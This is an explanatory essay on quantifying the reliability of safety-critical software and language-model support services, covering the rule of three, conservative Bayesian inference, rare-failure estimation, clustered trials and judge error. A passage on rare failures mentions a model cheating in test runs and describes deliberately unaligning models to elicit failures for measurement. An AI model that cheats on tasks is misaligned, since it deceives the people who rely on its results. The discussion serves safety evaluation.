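In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli start from a requirement ten times stricter, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. A system that only just met it would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take about 114 years on average.

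Butler and Finelli then examine two possible shortcuts. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement with a "reliability growth model". In an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to these figures and found that the program would need 23 repairs to meet the flight requirement. Even if the improvement continued as predicted, the 23rd fault would cause a failure so rarely that testers would need about 340,000 years to find it.

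The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, at least two fail together on about 3 inputs in a trillion. But software versions don't seem to fail independently. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than they would expect if the versions failed independently. And nobody can check independence at the very low failure rates that matter. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours. That is about a thousand times more often than if they failed independently, yet a test lasting a hundred years would probably contain no joint failure.

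Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely have to act but that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the test time falls from over a million years to 16 days. They thought this would seldom help with aircraft controls, which handle ten or more inputs a second. Fast testing is more promising for a support model, since the company can run many simulated conversations at once. But somebody still has to judge whether each answer was right, and Butler and Finelli observe that this often takes longer than running the program.

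Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian methods. As under Laplace's rule, an assessor with no prior opinion who sees a period without failures can expect only an even chance of another failure-free period of the same length. If she wants even odds of a billion hours without a failure, she must first observe a billion failure-free hours. If she can test for only a thousand hours and wants even odds of a million without a failure, she essentially has to believe, before testing, that the system can achieve this.

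Repairs also brought diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew by a factor of almost 12, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew by a factor of only about 3.7. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so later repairs remove faults that cause increasingly rare failures.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by their earlier message and noted that some requirements had become stricter. The protection system of a planned British reactor was to fail in at most one in a billion demands, a hundred times fewer than the requirement for the Sizewell B reactor twenty years earlier. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests feasible, but the doubt then shifted to whether the simulation was realistic and whether the oracle (the procedure that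 judges each result) could be trusted. They also wrote that the reliability anyone can justify claiming depends on the system and the available evidence. Some readers had credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, but they called it absurd to apply one limit to all systems.

### The figures in IEC 61508

Some engineers use the rule of three through an international standard, IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems. It grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to the most demanding, SIL 4. Annex D of its seventh part gives the record without failures that existing software needs for each level. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce the figures:

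| Level | Failure probability per demand | Clean demands for 95% | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 300 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 million |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 3,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 million |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 million |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 300,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion |

For 99% confidence, the 3 in these figures becomes 4.6. The one exception is SIL 1 in continuous use, where the printed figure is 460,000 hours. That is fewer than the 3 million needed for 95% confidence, so it must be a misprint of 4.6 million.

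The annex applies the rule of three to the strict end of each band, while Ladkin applies it to the lenient end, so his figures are ten times smaller. On the count alone, the support model's 3,000 conversations would match SIL 2 in the annex and SIL 3 in Ladkin's version. Neither match would give the model a SIL, because the standard's numerical requirements apply to whole safety functions, including their hardware.

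Critics mostly object to the conditions the figures depend on. Inputs in future use must have the same distribution as those in the record, and somebody must have noticed every failure. Ladkin considers the annex too brief for non-experts. He describes software whose developers had assured assessors that it didn't depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. A long record from places with good reception wouldn't have revealed this dependence. The annex also recommends its approach for operating systems. Ladkin thinks this is close to infeasible because an operating system hardly ever receives exactly the same sequence of inputs twice.

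*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* argues that an assessor cannot assume the conclusion nearly holds when the conditions nearly hold, because there are many points in software where a small change of input causes quite different behaviour.

Daniels and Tudor doubt that these statistics suit software at all. They imagine a program with a counter that overflows on the 65,536th run, so it succeeds 65,535 times and is then certain to fail. Their second example is a program that can't handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without failing, then fails on 29 February 2020.

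These are good objections to inferring a limit from just any long log, but they don't refute the method. A program that fails only on 29 February fails on about 1 in 1,461 days. If testers simulated about 4,400 randomly chosen dates, they would have a 95% chance of finding the fault. Four years of consecutive days aren't a random sample of dates. Daniels and Tudor also write that a failure means starting the experiment again, but the calculation with one failure shows that this isn't necessary if the software stays the same. They would prefer evidence that software is safe before it enters service, which is sensible advice for ordinary code but hard to follow for a learned system.

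### Driving 275 million miles without a death

The best-known use of the rule of three for learned systems is a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock. They asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) explain the calculation in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. In 2013, American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Three divided by that rate is 275 million miles, so self-driving cars would have to drive that far without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years.

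This only shows that the cars are no worse than human drivers. RAND estimated that showing they are 20% better would take about 5 billion miles, allowing for the deaths that will occur during the test. By 2020, the self-driving car company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads. It had also simulated more than 10 billion miles, which would be more than enough if simulated miles were as good evidence as real ones.

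The calculation uses only the miles driven and the number of deaths, so it treats a car with a well-tested emergency braking system the same as one without. Zhao and colleagues wanted to take into account what an assessor already knows about the car, without letting her assume more than that.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every range of failure rates. Few assessors know enough to specify one. An assessor may have good grounds for being 90% sure that the failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000, but none for distributing that 90% in any particular way over the lower values. If she picks a mathematically convenient curve, she adds unjustified assumptions, which can determine the answer when the trials contain no failures. In conservative Bayesian inference, she states only the beliefs she can defend,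 and the method uses whichever prior consistent with them gives the least favourable result.

Suppose the manager is 90% sure that p is at most 0.0001, and wants to know how sure she can be, given the log, that p is at most 0.001. The least favourable prior is the one that would leave her least sure of this, among all priors that put 90% of their probability at or below 0.0001.

He puts the whole 90% at exactly 0.0001, because any lower value would make the clean log more likely, and the log would then support her claim more strongly. He puts the other 10% just above 0.001, because any of it between 0.0001 and 0.001 would count in favour of her claim, and a short clean run would be enough to rule out a value far above 0.001.

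With this prior, her confidence after n successes is

0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ).

For n = 1,000, the first product is 0.814 and the second is 0.037, so her confidence is 0.814/0.851, or 95.7%. After all 3,000 successes, it is 99.3%. These figures are probabilities that the claim is true, which classical confidence levels are not. Any prior consistent with her starting point would give a probability at least as high.

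The result depends heavily on the 90%:

| Initial confidence that p ≤ 0.0001 | Confidence that p ≤ 0.001 after 1,000 successes | After 3,000 successes | Successes needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95.7% | 99.3% | 830 |
| 50% | 71% | 94% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 21% | 62% | 5,710 |
| 1% | 2% | 13% | 8,373 |

The rule of three requires about 3,000 successes whatever the assessor believes beforehand. A manager who starts out 90% sure needs far fewer, and one who starts out 10% sure needs almost twice as many. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. An assessor who is 90% sure that a car is a hundred times safer than a human driver needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as a human driver. An assessor who is only 10% sure needs 476 million.

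No number of successes can support a limit below 0.0001 here, because the opponent's 90% lies above any such limit and the manager's starting point doesn't rule that out.

Failures make the method severe. If one of the 3,000 conversations had failed, the opponent would move the 90% down to the lowest failure probability she considers possible, where a failure is most surprising. If she has said that no language model can do better than 1 in a million, her confidence that p is at most 0.001 falls from 99.3% to about 15%. If she hasn't set a minimum, it falls to zero. In Zhao and colleagues' example with 43 deaths, the method required 79 billion miles, compared with 6.4 billion for a uniform prior. They defend the difference on grounds of public safety. The method still seems extreme for the support model, since hardly anybody who is 90% sure of "at most 1 in 10,000" means "almost exactly 1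 in a million". She could soften the result by stating more of what she knows, provided she can defend that too.

The least favourable prior also depends on what the assessor wants to know. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* works out the worst case for the probability of future operation without failure. For the support model, with 90% of the prior at or below 0.0001 and 3,000 successes, the chance that the next 3,000 conversations all succeed could be as low as 72%. The least favourable prior here puts the remaining 10% at a failure probability of about 1 in 2,900, because a much worse model would probably have failed already and a much better one would probably get through the next 3,000.

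*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* describes a related method for language models that uses a range of priors and gives a range of reliabilities.

### Where the first 90% could come from

Most of the manager's advantage comes from what she believed before seeing the log, and that belief has to rest on other evidence. If she is 90% sure because the 3,000 conversations went well, she is counting them twice.

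The record of similar systems is one source of evidence. Suppose eight earlier models from the supplier all had failure probabilities of at most 0.0001. By the rule of succession, which Littlewood and Strigini also apply to development methods, the chance that the ninth does too is 9/10. But supporting a limit of 0.0001 for a single model at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 failure-free trials, so doing this for all eight would take about 240,000. The evaluator would also need a reason to think the ninth model is like the other eight. Littlewood and Strigini, writing about ordinary programs rather than learned systems, complain that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two software products are.

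Zhao and colleagues are more hopeful about simple safety systems with no learned parts. A self-driving car can have a separate device that only brings it to a safe stop, and engineers can verify that device by conventional methods. The support service could have a short program that compares every amount in a reply with the billing database and passes the customer to a clerk if any differ. If the manager is 90% sure that this program is free of faults and catches nearly everything serious, she has the 90% confidence she needs.

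John Rushby and Bev Littlewood worked out what a system gains from such a partner. In the version in *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a complex channel does the work and a simple one takes over if the first fails dangerously. Let A be the chance that the complex channel fails on a demand, B the chance that the simple one has a fault, and C the chance of a common cause that defeats both. The system's failure probability is then at most about

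C + (1 − C) × A × B.

With A and B at 1 in 1,000 and C at 1 in 100,000, this comes to 1.1 in 100,000, so two modest claims combine into a strong one. But C accounts for ten elevenths of the total, and its value here is a limit on what British nuclear companies may claim rather than a measurement.

The support model and its checker can both fail from a common cause. If the database holds a wrong balance, the model will quote it and the checker will approve it. The checker also reads only amounts, so it would miss a reply that tells a customer to pay a charge she doesn't owe, if the amount is right. When language models fail seriously, their replies are often correct in every detail that a simple program can check. A manager might still use a checker, some simulated conversations and the supplier's record to make a decent case for a claim as modest as 1 in 1,000. For claims as strong as people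 want for cars, Zhao and colleagues call justifying a strong enough prior "an unsolved problem".

### Estimating rare failures of language models

Developers testing language models often report that a failure never occurred. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) object in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* that "zero is not a rate". One of their examples is a study that found no cheating of a certain kind in 2,800 runs of an OpenAI model. By the rule of three, this supports an upper limit of about 0.11%, and a rate that high would mean a lot of cheating by a model with millions of users.

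Researchers with access to a model can now learn more from each trial by calculating how probable the model's answer was, as well as recording whether it failed. For example, a prompt that gets a harmless answer may have had a 1-in-10,000 chance of getting a harmful one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. They take the ten highest values from a small set of test prompts, plot them on a scale where extreme values should fall on a straight line, and extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use.

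When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider set of conditions, 72% of forecasts were that close. Their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. This accuracy is useful for such a long extrapolation, but a factor of ten either way is a wide margin for a safety claim.

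The forecast assumes that the test prompts and the prompts in use come from the same distribution. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* shows that the forecast can still be too low if the test set happens to lack a rare kind of prompt with a high failure rate. Otherwise it tends to be too high, which is the safer error. For example, if the support model fails on prompts about business tariffs and the test set contains none, the ten highest values come from other kinds of prompt, and the line through them doesn't reflect those failures.

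Importance sampling is another way to study rare failures. Researchers alter the model so that it fails often, collect the failures, and weight each one by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. Suppose an altered support model quotes a wrong balance in 100 of 1,000 answers, and the original was 10,000 times less likely to give each of those wrong answers. The original's estimated failure rate is 0.1/10,000, or 1 in 100,000. With direct testing, researchers would need about 100,000 answers on average to see one such failure.

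*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions (2026)* creates the altered model by shifting the original's internal activity towards unsafe behaviour. With 10 to 20 times fewer samples, its estimates matched those from direct sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, blend a small open model, Qwen 3 4B, with a less safe variant, and extrapolate from the blends to the original.

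Reichherzer and colleagues combine the two ideas. In one of their tests, a model has to write code that compares two secret passwords. The obvious version can leak information about the password through its running time, so the safe version always takes the same time. They had trained the model to write the safe version, and 2,000 runs typically contained no failure. They then reversed the effect of the training, continuing past the original model until failures were common. One batch of 1,024 runs contained 124 failures. They used the probabilities of those failing answers to calculate how fast the failure rate changes as the training effect returns, and extrapolated that trend back to the trained model.

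The estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements in 37 of 41 cases. The method estimated failure probabilities as low as about 1 in 100,000 with up to about 1,000 labelled runs, where direct measurement can take hundreds of thousands. The results are for versions of one fairly small model, Qwen3-8B, and the extrapolation relies on an observed trend that isn't guaranteed to hold.

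These methods can go wrong without any visible sign. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment (2026)* explains that if the altered model seldom produces a kind of failure that matters in the original, the few examples it does produce get enormous weights, and the estimate becomes erratic or collapses. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation (2026)* studies probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. It reports that an earlier method, which searches for inputs that trigger the failure, often finds none for the rarest cases and so estimates their probability as zero.

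To use the method of Reichherzer and colleagues, a manager would need a program that recognises the failure and the word-by-word probabilities of both the trained and the untrained model. Companies that buy access to a commercial model don't usually get these probabilities. She would also have to name the failure in advance. She could use the method to estimate how often the model misquotes a balance on a given set of bills, but her log of 3,000 real conversations also covers serious failures that nobody had thought to list.

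## What counts as one trial and one success

The support model's limit of 1 serious failure in 1,000 comes from dividing 3 by the number of clean trials, so it depends on what the manager counts as a trial. So far she has counted conversations. She could instead count 300 clean customers, or 18,000 clean replies if each conversation contains six.

| Unit | Clean trials | 95% upper limit on the failure probability |
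|---|---|---|
| Reply | 18,000 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Conversation | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Customer, over ten conversations | 300 | 1 in 100 |

If failures are independent, all three rows are equivalent, although the limit for replies looks the most impressive. A model that fails in 1 of 6,000 replies fails in about 1 of 1,000 conversations with six replies each, and fails at least once for about 1 in 100 customers who have ten conversations each. Splitting conversations into replies therefore doesn't strengthen the manager's evidence, and it could mislead someone who takes "1 in 6,000" to be the failure rate for conversations.

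Splitting conversations into replies can make the limit wrong if failures aren't independent. Suppose the model sometimes misreads a tariff at the start of a conversation and repeats the mistake in every reply. The six replies are then all right or all wrong, so replies fail at the same rate as conversations. The log supports a limit of 1 in 1,000 for both, and a manager who counted the 18,000 replies as independent trials would report a limit six times too low.

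### Matching the unit to the claim

A customer with a billing dispute cares whether the conversation settles it correctly, so a claim about disputes needs to count each conversation as one trial. The assessor also has to say where a conversation starts and ends. In Zhao's example, it starts with a new request and ends when the customer gets an adequate answer, is referred to a person or gives up, or when the conversation reaches a fixed length. The assessor should decide how to score each ending before she looks at the results. If customers gave up in 100 of the 3,000 conversations, the record is free of serious failures only if giving up doesn't count as one.

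Assessors of self-driving cars can count each mile, hour or journey as one trial. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake once in 100,000 journeys, always while leaving a parking space. If the test journeys are 20 miles long, the test will find one mistake per 2 million miles. A taxi service whose journeys average 2 miles would see one per 200,000 miles. The test's rate per journey would be right for the taxis, but its rate per mile would be ten times too low.

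It is harder to identify a single trial when testers adapt to what the model does. Suppose an expert tries to provoke a harmful answer with a hundred prompts, choosing each one based on the last reply. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, counts all hundred prompts as one trial because they are neither independent nor alike. A second trial would mean starting again with a different tester or a new random seed, with nothing carried over from the first.

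Kaur also gives an example of a published result that mixes two units. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported harmful responses in four cases among 328 prompts. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the four cases are prompts. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, so the rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%. Users would want to know this rate because they receive responses. Kaur looked at nine public documents from AI developers and found only one result with an exact count of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the nine gave the information about dependence needed to interpret the counts.

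### Ten conversations with the same customer

Each customer has ten conversations with the support model, and a customer with an unusual tariff has it in all ten. Statisticians measure this dependence with the intraclass correlation, ρ, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between customers. When failures are rare, ρ is also roughly the chance that one conversation fails given that another with the same customer did.

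*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same measure for texts by the same writer, together with the design effect, which Leslie Kish described for surveys in 1965. For groups of m trials, the design effect is

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The design effect is how many times larger the variance of an estimate is than it would be with independent trials. If ρ, the correlation between outcomes for the same customer, is 0.2, the design effect for ten conversations per customer is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The 3,000 conversations then carry about as much information as 1,071 independent ones (3,000/2.8), and the upper limit on the failure probability rises from 0.10% to 0.28%.

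If the manager wants more evidence, she should look for new customers. Another 300 customers with ten conversations each would double the effective number to 2,143. Another ten conversations with each existing customer would raise it only to 1,250. No number of conversations with the same 300 customers would raise it above 300/0.2 = 1,500.

Kaur warns that using the design effect in this way is only a rough guide when there are no failures, because it describes the variance of an estimate. She prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each customer has her own failure rate, drawn from a flexible curve between 0 and 1. With ρ at 0.2, the manager's limit under this model is 0.19%, the same as about 1,616 independent conversations would give, so the figure of 1,071 is on the cautious side for this log.

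Both calculations need a value for ρ, but the manager can't estimate it from a record without failures. Every customer has ten successes out of ten, so there is no variation to divide into differences between customers and differences within them, and the same log could occur whether ρ was 0 or 0.9.

She can avoid the problem by counting each customer once. Three hundred customers with no failures give an upper limit of about 1% on the chance that a customer has at least one failure in ten conversations. The same limit applies to conversations, since the share of conversations that fail can't exceed the share of customers with a failure. It holds for any value of ρ, but it assumes that customers are independent, which would be wrong if one faulty database update could affect many of them.

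Otherwise she has to take ρ from somewhere else, such as an earlier version of the service or the minor mistakes in the same log. Published values for language models vary widely. *Who Gets Named* (2026) found a correlation of 0.258 between responses to the same prompt, which made 2,400 responses equivalent to 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests advice on industrial maintenance, with about 45 questions for each underlying rule. The correlation there was about 0.9, so the whole test was equivalent to only 127 to 133 independent questions. Neither figure is for conversations with the same customer, so 0.2 is only a plausible assumption.

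Even a small correlation matters when the groups are large. *A Cluster Randomized Study of The Safety of Integrated Treatment of Trachoma*, a drug trial in Mali, was designed to include 1,500 people in each treatment group, about 750 from each village. Everyone in a village received the same treatment, but the researchers hadn't allowed for this when they chose the sample size, and they later called the trial "grossly underpowered". With a correlation of only 0.01 within villages, the design effect would have been about 8.5, and 1,500 people would have provided as much information as about 177 people sampled independently.

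### Error bars for language-model tests

Much of the current advice on grouped questions goes back to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which recommends that developers calculate clustered standard errors and report the number of groups beside the number of questions. Clustered standard errors allow results within a group to be correlated. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but only 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test.

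These formulas fail when every trial succeeds. They estimate uncertainty from the variation in the scores, and 3,000 successes have no variation, so the standard error is zero with or without clustering. The manager would report a success rate of 100% with a margin of error of zero. She needs the exact calculation behind the rule of three, or a model like Kaur's, to get a useful limit.

An estimated success rate can be unreliable when the trials come from few groups, even if there are many failures. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems with many variants of each template. The standard deviation of a small model's score was 2.7 percentage points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, but 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. With 10 templates, ordinary 95% confidence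 intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

Resampling whole templates from the same test raised this to 85%, which is still too low, because ten templates contain little information about how much templates differ. When Qiu instead estimated ρ from other questions and widened the ordinary intervals by the square root of the design effect, the intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time. Qiu recommends a pilot with at least 15 sources, kept separate from the questions in the main test.

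The correction worked less well when the score was the chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts. With 10 templates, the widened intervals contained the true score only 76% of the time. A correction that works for one definition of success may therefore fail for another. Qiu also cites Bowyer and colleagues, who warned in 2025 that the usual intervals are unreliable for tests with a few hundred questions or fewer.

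### Failures that the judge misses

So far the manager has assumed that a conversation marked as a success really was one. Whether it was depends on the oracle, which could be a set of rules, a human reviewer, another language model or the absence of complaints. A customer who is wrongly told she owes £40 may pay without complaining, and the last of these oracles would then count the conversation as a success.

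Doctors have the same problem with side effects. When a study finds no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long.

Suppose a judge reviews all 3,000 conversations and never flags a good one, but misses half of all serious failures:

1. If the failure probability is p, the judge flags a conversation with probability p/2.
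2. The judge flagged none of the 3,000, so the 95% upper limit on p/2 is 1 in 1,000.
3. The upper limit on p is therefore 1 in 500.

The manager needs 6,000 conversations without a flag to support a limit of 1 in 1,000 with this judge. In general, if the judge catches a share s of failures and flags none of n conversations, the limit is 3/(sn).

There is also a formula for correcting an observed success rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows why the share of answers that a judge passes is a biased estimate of the share that are correct. If 99% of the conversations were really successful, this judge would pass all of those and half of the rest, 99.5% in total. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the correction

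true success rate = (share passed + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1),

where q₀ is the chance that the judge rejects a bad answer and q₁ the chance that it passes a good one. Here q₀ is 0.5 and q₁ is 1, so 99.5% becomes 99%. But if the judge passed everything, the corrected rate is still 100%. For a clean log, the correction changes nothing, and the manager has to adjust the upper limit instead.

She can estimate what share of failures the judge catches by giving it conversations that people have already marked as failures. If it catches 20 out of 40, the best estimate is 50%, but the 95% lower limit is about 36%. If she uses 36%, the limit on p becomes about 0.28%. She can be only 90% confident in that limit, because it combines two 95% limits. It will be too low if real failures are harder to spot than the ones she used for the check.

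The calculation assumes that the judge misses failures at random. If half of all failures are wrong balances that come from the billing database, and the judge checks balances against the same database, it will miss all the wrong balances and may catch every other failure. The log then supports a limit of 1 in 1,000 for the other failures and no limit for wrong balances. More conversations or a second check by the same judge wouldn't help.

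Repeated judging also adds little in practice. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) asked language models to judge each item ten times. On one set of items, VerifyBench, the ten judgements were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

Zhao lists several other known biases. Model judges can favour longer answers, answers in a particular position and answers like their own. Human reviewers disagree with each other, and Zhou and colleagues found that people overlooked some wrong answers from earlier language models, particularly to difficult questions. If the manager changes the judge or its instructions, the measured failure rate may change even though the service hasn't.

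### How bad a failure has to be

The manager's record contains no serious failures, but it may include awkward phrases, unanswered questions and small mistakes that the customer noticed. Zhao recommends grading failures by severity, defining each grade with examples, and stating which grades a claim covers.

Which failures she counts affects how much she can learn. Minor failures are usually more common, so 3,000 conversations may be enough to estimate their rate and see whether they cluster by customer. But a low rate of minor failures doesn't guarantee a low rate of serious ones, because the model could be careful with wording and still misread business tariffs. She also has to decide in advance which failures count, since anyone can produce a clean record by deciding afterwards that the failures weren't serious.

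### Records that leave out the type of failure

Failures of the same severity can differ in type, and a record that gives only their total may lead to false confidence. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied this with a monitor for a self-driving car. Each time the car's main software proposes a movement, the monitor either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening when the movement is safe (a false alarm) or by allowing an unsafe movement (a missed danger).

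One trial is one decision by the monitor, even though each decision draws on many camera and radar readings. Later events usually show whether the monitor was right to allow a movement, but they may not show whether it was right to intervene, because a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that braking was necessary. Analysts then have to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, usually by simulation.

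Salako and Muhammad use conservative Bayesian inference, the method with the least favourable prior. Their assessor starts 90% confident that the monitor's total failure probability is at most about 1 in 9 billion, and wants to be 95% confident in an upper limit on it. They prove four theorems, which differ in whether the record gives the type of each failure and whether the assessor sets a minimum for the total failure probability only or for each type separately.

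All four theorems give the same answer until there is a failure, after which their answers differ. Suppose the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions, enough for 95% confidence in a certain limit, and then fails once. The table shows roughly how many more successes the assessor needs to regain that confidence.

| | Record gives only the number of failures | Record gives the type of each failure |
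|---|---|---|
| Minimum for the total only | 10 billion (Theorem 1) | No number is enough (Theorem 3) |
| Minimum for each type | 10 billion (Theorem 2) | 10 trillion (Theorem 4) |

The figure is infinite because the assessor hasn't excluded the possibility that a good monitor never raises false alarms and only ever misses dangers. The least favourable prior puts the whole 90% on this kind of monitor, so one false alarm in the record reduces her confidence to zero. If the record shows only "one failure", without its type, the failure could have been a missed danger, so some of her confidence survives and the monitor looks better than it would if the false alarm had been recorded as one.

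The assessor in the left-hand column makes the most cautious calculation possible for the record she has. But conservative Bayesian inference guarantees this only for a given record and statistical model, so it doesn't guarantee that her answer would still be cautious if she knew more about the failures.

The difference is much smaller for the support model. In the earlier example, the manager ruled out failure probabilities below 1 in a million and ignored the type of failure, and one failure reduced her confidence in a limit of 1 in 1,000 to about 15%. Now suppose that the failure was a wrong balance, that the only other type is disclosing another customer's account, and that she rules out probabilities below 1 in 2 million for each. The same failure then reduces her confidence to about 6%. To get back to 95%, she needs about 7,700 conversations in total if she ignores the type and 9,300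 if she includes it. If she includes it without setting a separate minimum for each type, she can't get back to 95%.

A confidence of zero after one failure seems too extreme to guide a decision, since few people believe that a good monitor never raises false alarms. The assessor can avoid it by setting a minimum rate for each type of failure, if she has evidence for one, such as the error rates of similar monitors. If an old log doesn't show which type each failure was, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination and using the lowest. Two failures, for example, could be two false alarms, two missed dangers, or one of each.

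Their figures are illustrative, and they assume that the analysts classify every decision correctly. The four theorems also assume that decisions are independent, although successive ones may come from the same stretch of road. In a separate calculation, Salako and Muhammad allowed the assessor some doubt about independence. As the failure-free run grew, her worst-case confidence rose at first, then fell towards zero. We would also expect a very long run without failures from a monitor that stays in easy conditions for a long time and fails often once they change.

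## The reference class problem and the rules proposed for it

A manager who has settled what counts as a trial and as a success still has to decide which trials to use for the conversation she is assessing. The Victorian logician John Venn illustrated the difficulty with an imaginary man, John Smith, who is thirty, lives in India and has cancer. In Venn's illustrative figures, 98 in 100 men aged thirty live another year, but only 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 men with cancer do. Smith belongs to all three groups, so the estimate of his chance of surviving the year depends on which group is used.

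Each figure leads to a conclusion about Smith by a form of argument called the statistical syllogism:

1. A proportion r of the Rs are T.
2. The individual c is an R.
3. So the probability that c is T is r.

Here R is the reference class and T is the outcome, living another year. The premises can be true for all three classes, yet the conclusions are 98%, 90% and 20%. Venn pointed out that general statements without proportions can't all be true and still conflict like this. A single thirty-year-old man with cancer would show that "all men of thirty survive the year" and "no man with cancer survives the year" can't both be true, whereas Smith's case doesn't show that any of the three survival rates is wrong.

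The support model's manager has the same choice to make. Suppose the next customer writes in Portuguese to dispute a charge, and that 400 conversations in the log were about disputed charges, two of them in Portuguese. If she treats the trials as i.i.d., the log supports these limits:

| Reference class | Clean trials | 95% upper limit on the failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| All billing conversations | 3,000 | 0.1% |
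| Disputed charges | 400 | 0.75% |
| Portuguese conversations | 30 | 9.5% |
| Disputed charges in Portuguese | 2 | 78% |
| This conversation alone | 0 | None |

The narrower classes resemble the customer's case more closely but contain fewer trials. The narrowest class contains only the case itself, for which there are no statistics.

The 0.1% in the first row limits only the average failure rate over all billing conversations, and a model that failed in one in ten Portuguese conversations and no others would still meet it. So the manager can infer very little from it about Portuguese unless she assumes that the model fails about equally often in every language. Even the 9.5% may be too low. If each customer always writes in the same language, the 30 Portuguese conversations came from only three people, and counting each person once gives a limit of 63% on the chance that a Portuguese-speaking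 customer has at least one failure in ten conversations.

Venn advised ignoring one attribute after another, enlarging the class until the extra cases no longer make up for the loss of resemblance. Insurers in his day did something similar. They charged men with tuberculosis a higher premium and sorted trades into ordinary, hazardous and extra-hazardous, but they didn't calculate a separate rate for every trade. The approach is sensible, but Venn had no formula for weighing resemblance against the number of cases.

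### A problem for every kind of probability

The difficulty seems to come from treating probabilities as frequencies, so another definition of probability might avoid it. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the other main definitions have versions of the same problem. Applied to the support model, they look like this:

- On the classical definition, a probability is the share of equally possible cases in which the event happens. If the cases are "success" and "failure", the chance of failure is 1/2. If they are "success", "wrong balance" and "disclosed account", it is 2/3.
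- On the logical definition, it is the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis. The answer depends on which evidence the assessor includes and on the language in which she describes it.
- On the propensity definition, it is the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome. The next conversation belongs to the set-up "this model answers a billing question" and also to "this model answers in Portuguese".
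- On the subjective definition, it is a person's degree of belief. Once we require beliefs to match known frequencies, we have to say which frequencies.

Some versions of these definitions escape the problem, but Hájek called them "no-theory" theories because they don't make clear why anyone should be guided by such probabilities. Bruno de Finetti, for example, required only that a person's degrees of belief be consistent. Devanesan (2023) observes in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* that someone could then be 99% sure that the sun will explode tomorrow, provided they were 1% sure that it won't.

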